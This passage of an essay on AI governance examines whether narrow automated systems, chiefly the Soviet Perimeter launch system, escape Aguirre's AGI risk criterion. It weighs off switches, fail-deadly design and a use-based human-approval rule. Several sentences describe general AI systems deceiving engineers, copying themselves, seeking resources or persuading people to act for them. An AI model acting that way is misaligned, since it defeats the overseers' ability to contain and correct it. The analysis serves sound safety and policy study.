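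If the harm an automated nuclear system can do depends mainly on the weapons it controls, then nobody can call a system safe by looking only at its intelligence or generality. That dependence on weapons supports the counterexample to the claim that narrow systems are safe more than it undermines it.

Sotos goes further and argues that adding one more dangerous intelligence to the world may hardly matter. Suppose N independent actors could each end civilization, each with a probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does is:

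ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

If 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, the chance that at least one of them will have done so reaches 50% after 231 years. Adding a superintelligent machine with the same chance would shorten that time by 28 days.

The result depends on there already being thousands of such actors, but only the United States and Russia have nuclear arsenals large enough for the worst climate scenarios. If each had, for illustration, a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of starting a war on that scale, the median time until one would be 346 years. Because there are so few actors, adding an automatic launcher with the same annual chance would cut the median to 231 years.

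The weapons reply also leaves out the control system, which can vary while the weapons stay the same. It affects whether a launch happens, although the warheads largely determine how bad one would be. With a timer, a broken telephone line could have launched the Soviet arsenal after activation. With explosion sensors, a broken line alone could not have done so, and with a crew, somebody could still have refused to launch.

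### Whether the example ever existed

People also kept the decision to launch. Perimeter apparently had a crew, and Soviet planners rejected the automatic version as too dangerous, a judgment that required no theory of general intelligence. The counterexample is therefore only a design that a government considered. A hypothetical case can still expose a gap in a criterion, but it cannot show that governments are likely to build a system that the criterion misses, and the Soviet decision is some evidence that they are not.

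Writing on AI risk often fails to distinguish the version of Perimeter that was rejected from the one that apparently entered service. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses Perimeter to illustrate how a commitment can become dangerous, and describes it as automatic and largely irrevocable. That description fits the rejected version much better. The same passage calls Perimeter a credible commitment intended as a deterrent, although the Soviet Union kept it secret.

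*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Perimeter is good evidence that some people wanted to automate them, since Oleg Belyakov's 1985 paper called for it, but weak evidence that anyone did. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) calls the system semiautonomous, which fits the evidence better, and Horowitz and colleagues warn that former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic it was.

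*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) cites a 1980 false alarm as a lesson about giving up human control. NORAD's computers were not autonomous agents, so the case is better evidence of what people contribute than of how such agents behave. The AI Incident Database's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* treats Oko's error as an AI incident. It reprints an encyclopedia article's claim that Soviet strategy required an immediate counterattack on warning, which Podvig's research makes very doubtful.

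The history therefore supports a more modest lesson than these uses suggest. Narrow machines gave false warnings, which people rejected. One state then came close enough to removing people from the decision that a senior official argued for it in writing.

### Staying in its domain, and the off switch

Defenders of narrow AI can point out that a narrow system does only its own job. No version of Perimeter could have copied itself to other computers, deceived its engineers or tried to obtain more missiles, which are the behaviours that make a highly capable general system hard to contain.

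A narrow system can do catastrophic harm without leaving its domain if the domain contains enough destructive power. For the automatic version of Perimeter, that domain would have been launching nuclear missiles.

The off switch is a better safeguard, and it would have worked as long as the leaders could reach the system. But losing contact with them was one of the conditions for launch, so the system would have acted only when they could not switch it off. Once the missiles were in the air, switching the system off would not have stopped them.

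An off switch is a weak safeguard for any system meant to outlive its operators. They can use it on ordinary days, when the system was not going to act anyway, but they may be dead when it does act. Aguirre's scheme does not solve this problem, because it requires a kill switch only for systems with all three properties.

### Whether the criterion covers this kind of harm

Aguirre could answer that he was writing about a different problem. He is concerned that people will lose control of machines that can outthink them, and he says governing advanced AI will require far more than his main provisions. A Perimeter launch would not give a machine control over people. Rendall and colleagues make the same distinction, treating war between states as a familiar danger of an arms race and the loss of humanity's future to more intelligent agents as a new one.

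This answer largely succeeds. The counterexample does not refute the claim that loss of control is most likely in systems that have all three properties, and someone trying to prevent a machine takeover should not worry about seismic sensors.

The essay's summary makes a broader statement. Aguirre contrasts AGI with "Tool AI", controllable AI that lacks AGI's full combination of properties, and describes the dangers of Tool AI as "risks we can govern" and not existential threats to human agency and civilization. That is too reassuring for a tool connected to a nuclear arsenal. Governments may well be able to govern that risk, but it could still threaten civilization.

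Another part of the essay would close the gap. Aguirre wants guarantees that limit what an autonomous system can do, each giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Nobody could supply such a guarantee for automatic launch, because the necessary test would take thousands of years. If a government applied this standard to every autonomous system connected to weapons, the automatic Perimeter would fail because of its use and its untestable error rate, regardless of how many properties it had.

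### Whether a light switch would do as well

A sceptic might object that the same argument applies to a light switch. If one were connected to the missiles, anyone who brushed against it could start a nuclear war, yet nobody would conclude that light switches are dangerous. On this view, the argument doesn't support any conclusion about AI either.

Most of this is right, and the case does not show that AI is more dangerous than simpler machinery. But it is still a counterexample, whether or not Perimeter counts as AI, because it shows that a system with almost no intelligence can pose a considerable danger.

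No government would connect its arsenal to a light switch, but one might connect a warning computer that had detected every test launch for twenty years. People give a machine more authority because it does a narrow task well, and automation bias then makes them less likely to question it. A better narrow system may therefore make fewer errors and still be more dangerous, if someone removes the crew because of its record.

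Narrowness can also cause errors. Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive itself reliably enough, even though driving is nominally a narrow task. Nuclear warning is similar. Petrov drew on his idea of how a real war would begin, which was not in the sensor data. A more general system could use such knowledge, so it might raise fewer false alarms, even though greater generality increases the risk of losing control. Language models have answered erratically in simulated crises, which suggests that this benefit is not yet available.

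### Causing a catastrophe and making one more likely

The counterexample shows that a narrow system can be a cause of catastrophe. Without the automatic launcher, the missiles would have stayed in their silos that night, so it would be a cause in the ordinary sense, even though the war would also have needed warheads, leaders who switched the system on and an enemy who fired back. The counterexample does not show that automation makes catastrophe more likely.

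Whether automation raises the probability of war depends on what it replaces. Comparing Perimeter with and without its crew is fairly simple, because both versions share every other condition. Suppose the crew would refuse a share r of mistaken launches. Removing the crew then multiplies the chance of a mistaken launch by:

1 / (1 − r)

Removing the crew doubles the chance of a launch if the crew would refuse half of the launch orders, and makes it ten times as high if the crew would refuse nine in ten. Removing the crew makes no difference only if it would always obey.

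This calculation assumes that leaders would switch on both versions equally often, but they might be more reluctant to switch on a machine that nobody could overrule. If the crew in the other version refuses nine mistaken launches in ten, leaders would have to switch on the automatic version one-tenth as often for the two to be equally dangerous. Expecting that much restraint seems optimistic, since the main reason to build the automatic version would be to use it in a crisis.

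Comparing Perimeter with having no such system is much harder. Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less hasty, and a publicly known system might deter an attack, but such a system also adds a way for a war to start. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so it is uncertain whether the system raises or lowers the overall risk of war.

AI can also raise the danger without playing a part in a launch. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how an AI arms race between two nuclear states could become military and make a first strike more likely. Rendall and colleagues add that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. If so, a race to build general AI could push some governments towards very simple automatic launchers, and the two dangers that Aguirre's criterion separates would then be linked.

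### The features that make the difference

Changing the automatic Perimeter one feature at a time shows which of them matter.

The harm a false reading can cause depends on what the system controls. An error that could launch missiles would only make noise if the system were connected to a siren instead. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include something close to this in their measure of "efficacy", which combines how much a system can do with how consequential its surroundings are, on a scale from 0 to 5. NORAD's computers and Oko score about 2, because they could affect the world only through people. The automatic version of Perimeter scores 3 or 4. It cannot reach 5, because the top level is for systems with broad control over their surroundings, and Perimeter could do only one thing. The scale therefore underrates a machine with a single catastrophic action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest adding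 speed, scale and reversibility, which would help.

Whether an action can be undone matters independently of whether it is automated. The nearly automatic rule that sent American bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980 did no harm, because the crews could shut down their engines. If the same rule had launched missiles, nobody could have recalled them.

Speed matters because it leaves no time for anyone to notice a mistake. Perimeter's speed is partly a choice. The system launches only after nuclear explosions, when it is already too late to launch before impact, so its designers could have added a delay of hours. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests enforced pauses for fast-moving automated systems, like the halt in trading during the crash of 2010. A delay would have given leaders who were cut off time to restore contact, though the command rockets might not have survived that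 long in a real war.

An opponent's response can turn one mistaken launch into an exchange. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes a fictional story in which one system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates at once, and the other side's automated forces strike back. Inspecting the first system alone would not reveal this danger, because it also depends on how the other side's forces respond.

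Whether a narrow system is safe depends partly on what it does when something goes wrong. A nuclear power station's emergency shutdown system is also narrow, fast and automatic, yet it makes people safer, because a false reading only turns the reactor off. Horowitz and colleagues describe Perimeter as a "fail deadly" mechanism, since the loss of the country's leaders moves it closer to launching.

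### A rule based on use

These features suggest a different rule, that a machine should need a person's approval for any action that could kill on a mass scale, could not be undone, and would happen too fast to stop. The case for requiring approval is stronger when an armed opponent is likely to respond. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) contains a simpler version, which would reject giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits and safeguards.

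| System | Under Aguirre's tiers, before any exception for use | Under a rule based on use |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD's computers | No requirements | Allowed, with independent data and a check before forces move |
| Oko | No requirements | Allowed, on the same terms |
| Perimeter with a crew | At most, the requirements for one strong property | Allowed only if the crew has time, information and permission to refuse |
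| Automatic Perimeter | The requirements for one strong property | Forbidden |

Perimeter with a crew is the difficult case, because it is still unknown how much freedom the officers would have to refuse. If they had none, the system would be effectively automatic. Even a good rule would therefore not be enough to judge the real Perimeter with confidence.

The rule is also weaker than Aguirre's criterion for capable general systems, because it depends on knowing which actuators a system has. An inspector could find Perimeter's by following the cables, but a general system might persuade people to act for it or break into equipment that nobody meant it to use, so a list of its actuators is never complete. The danger of such a system is therefore easier to judge from its abilities than from its connections. Connections are the better guide for a narrow system, and a regulator who looked only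 at abilities would approve the automatic Perimeter with less scrutiny than a chatbot.
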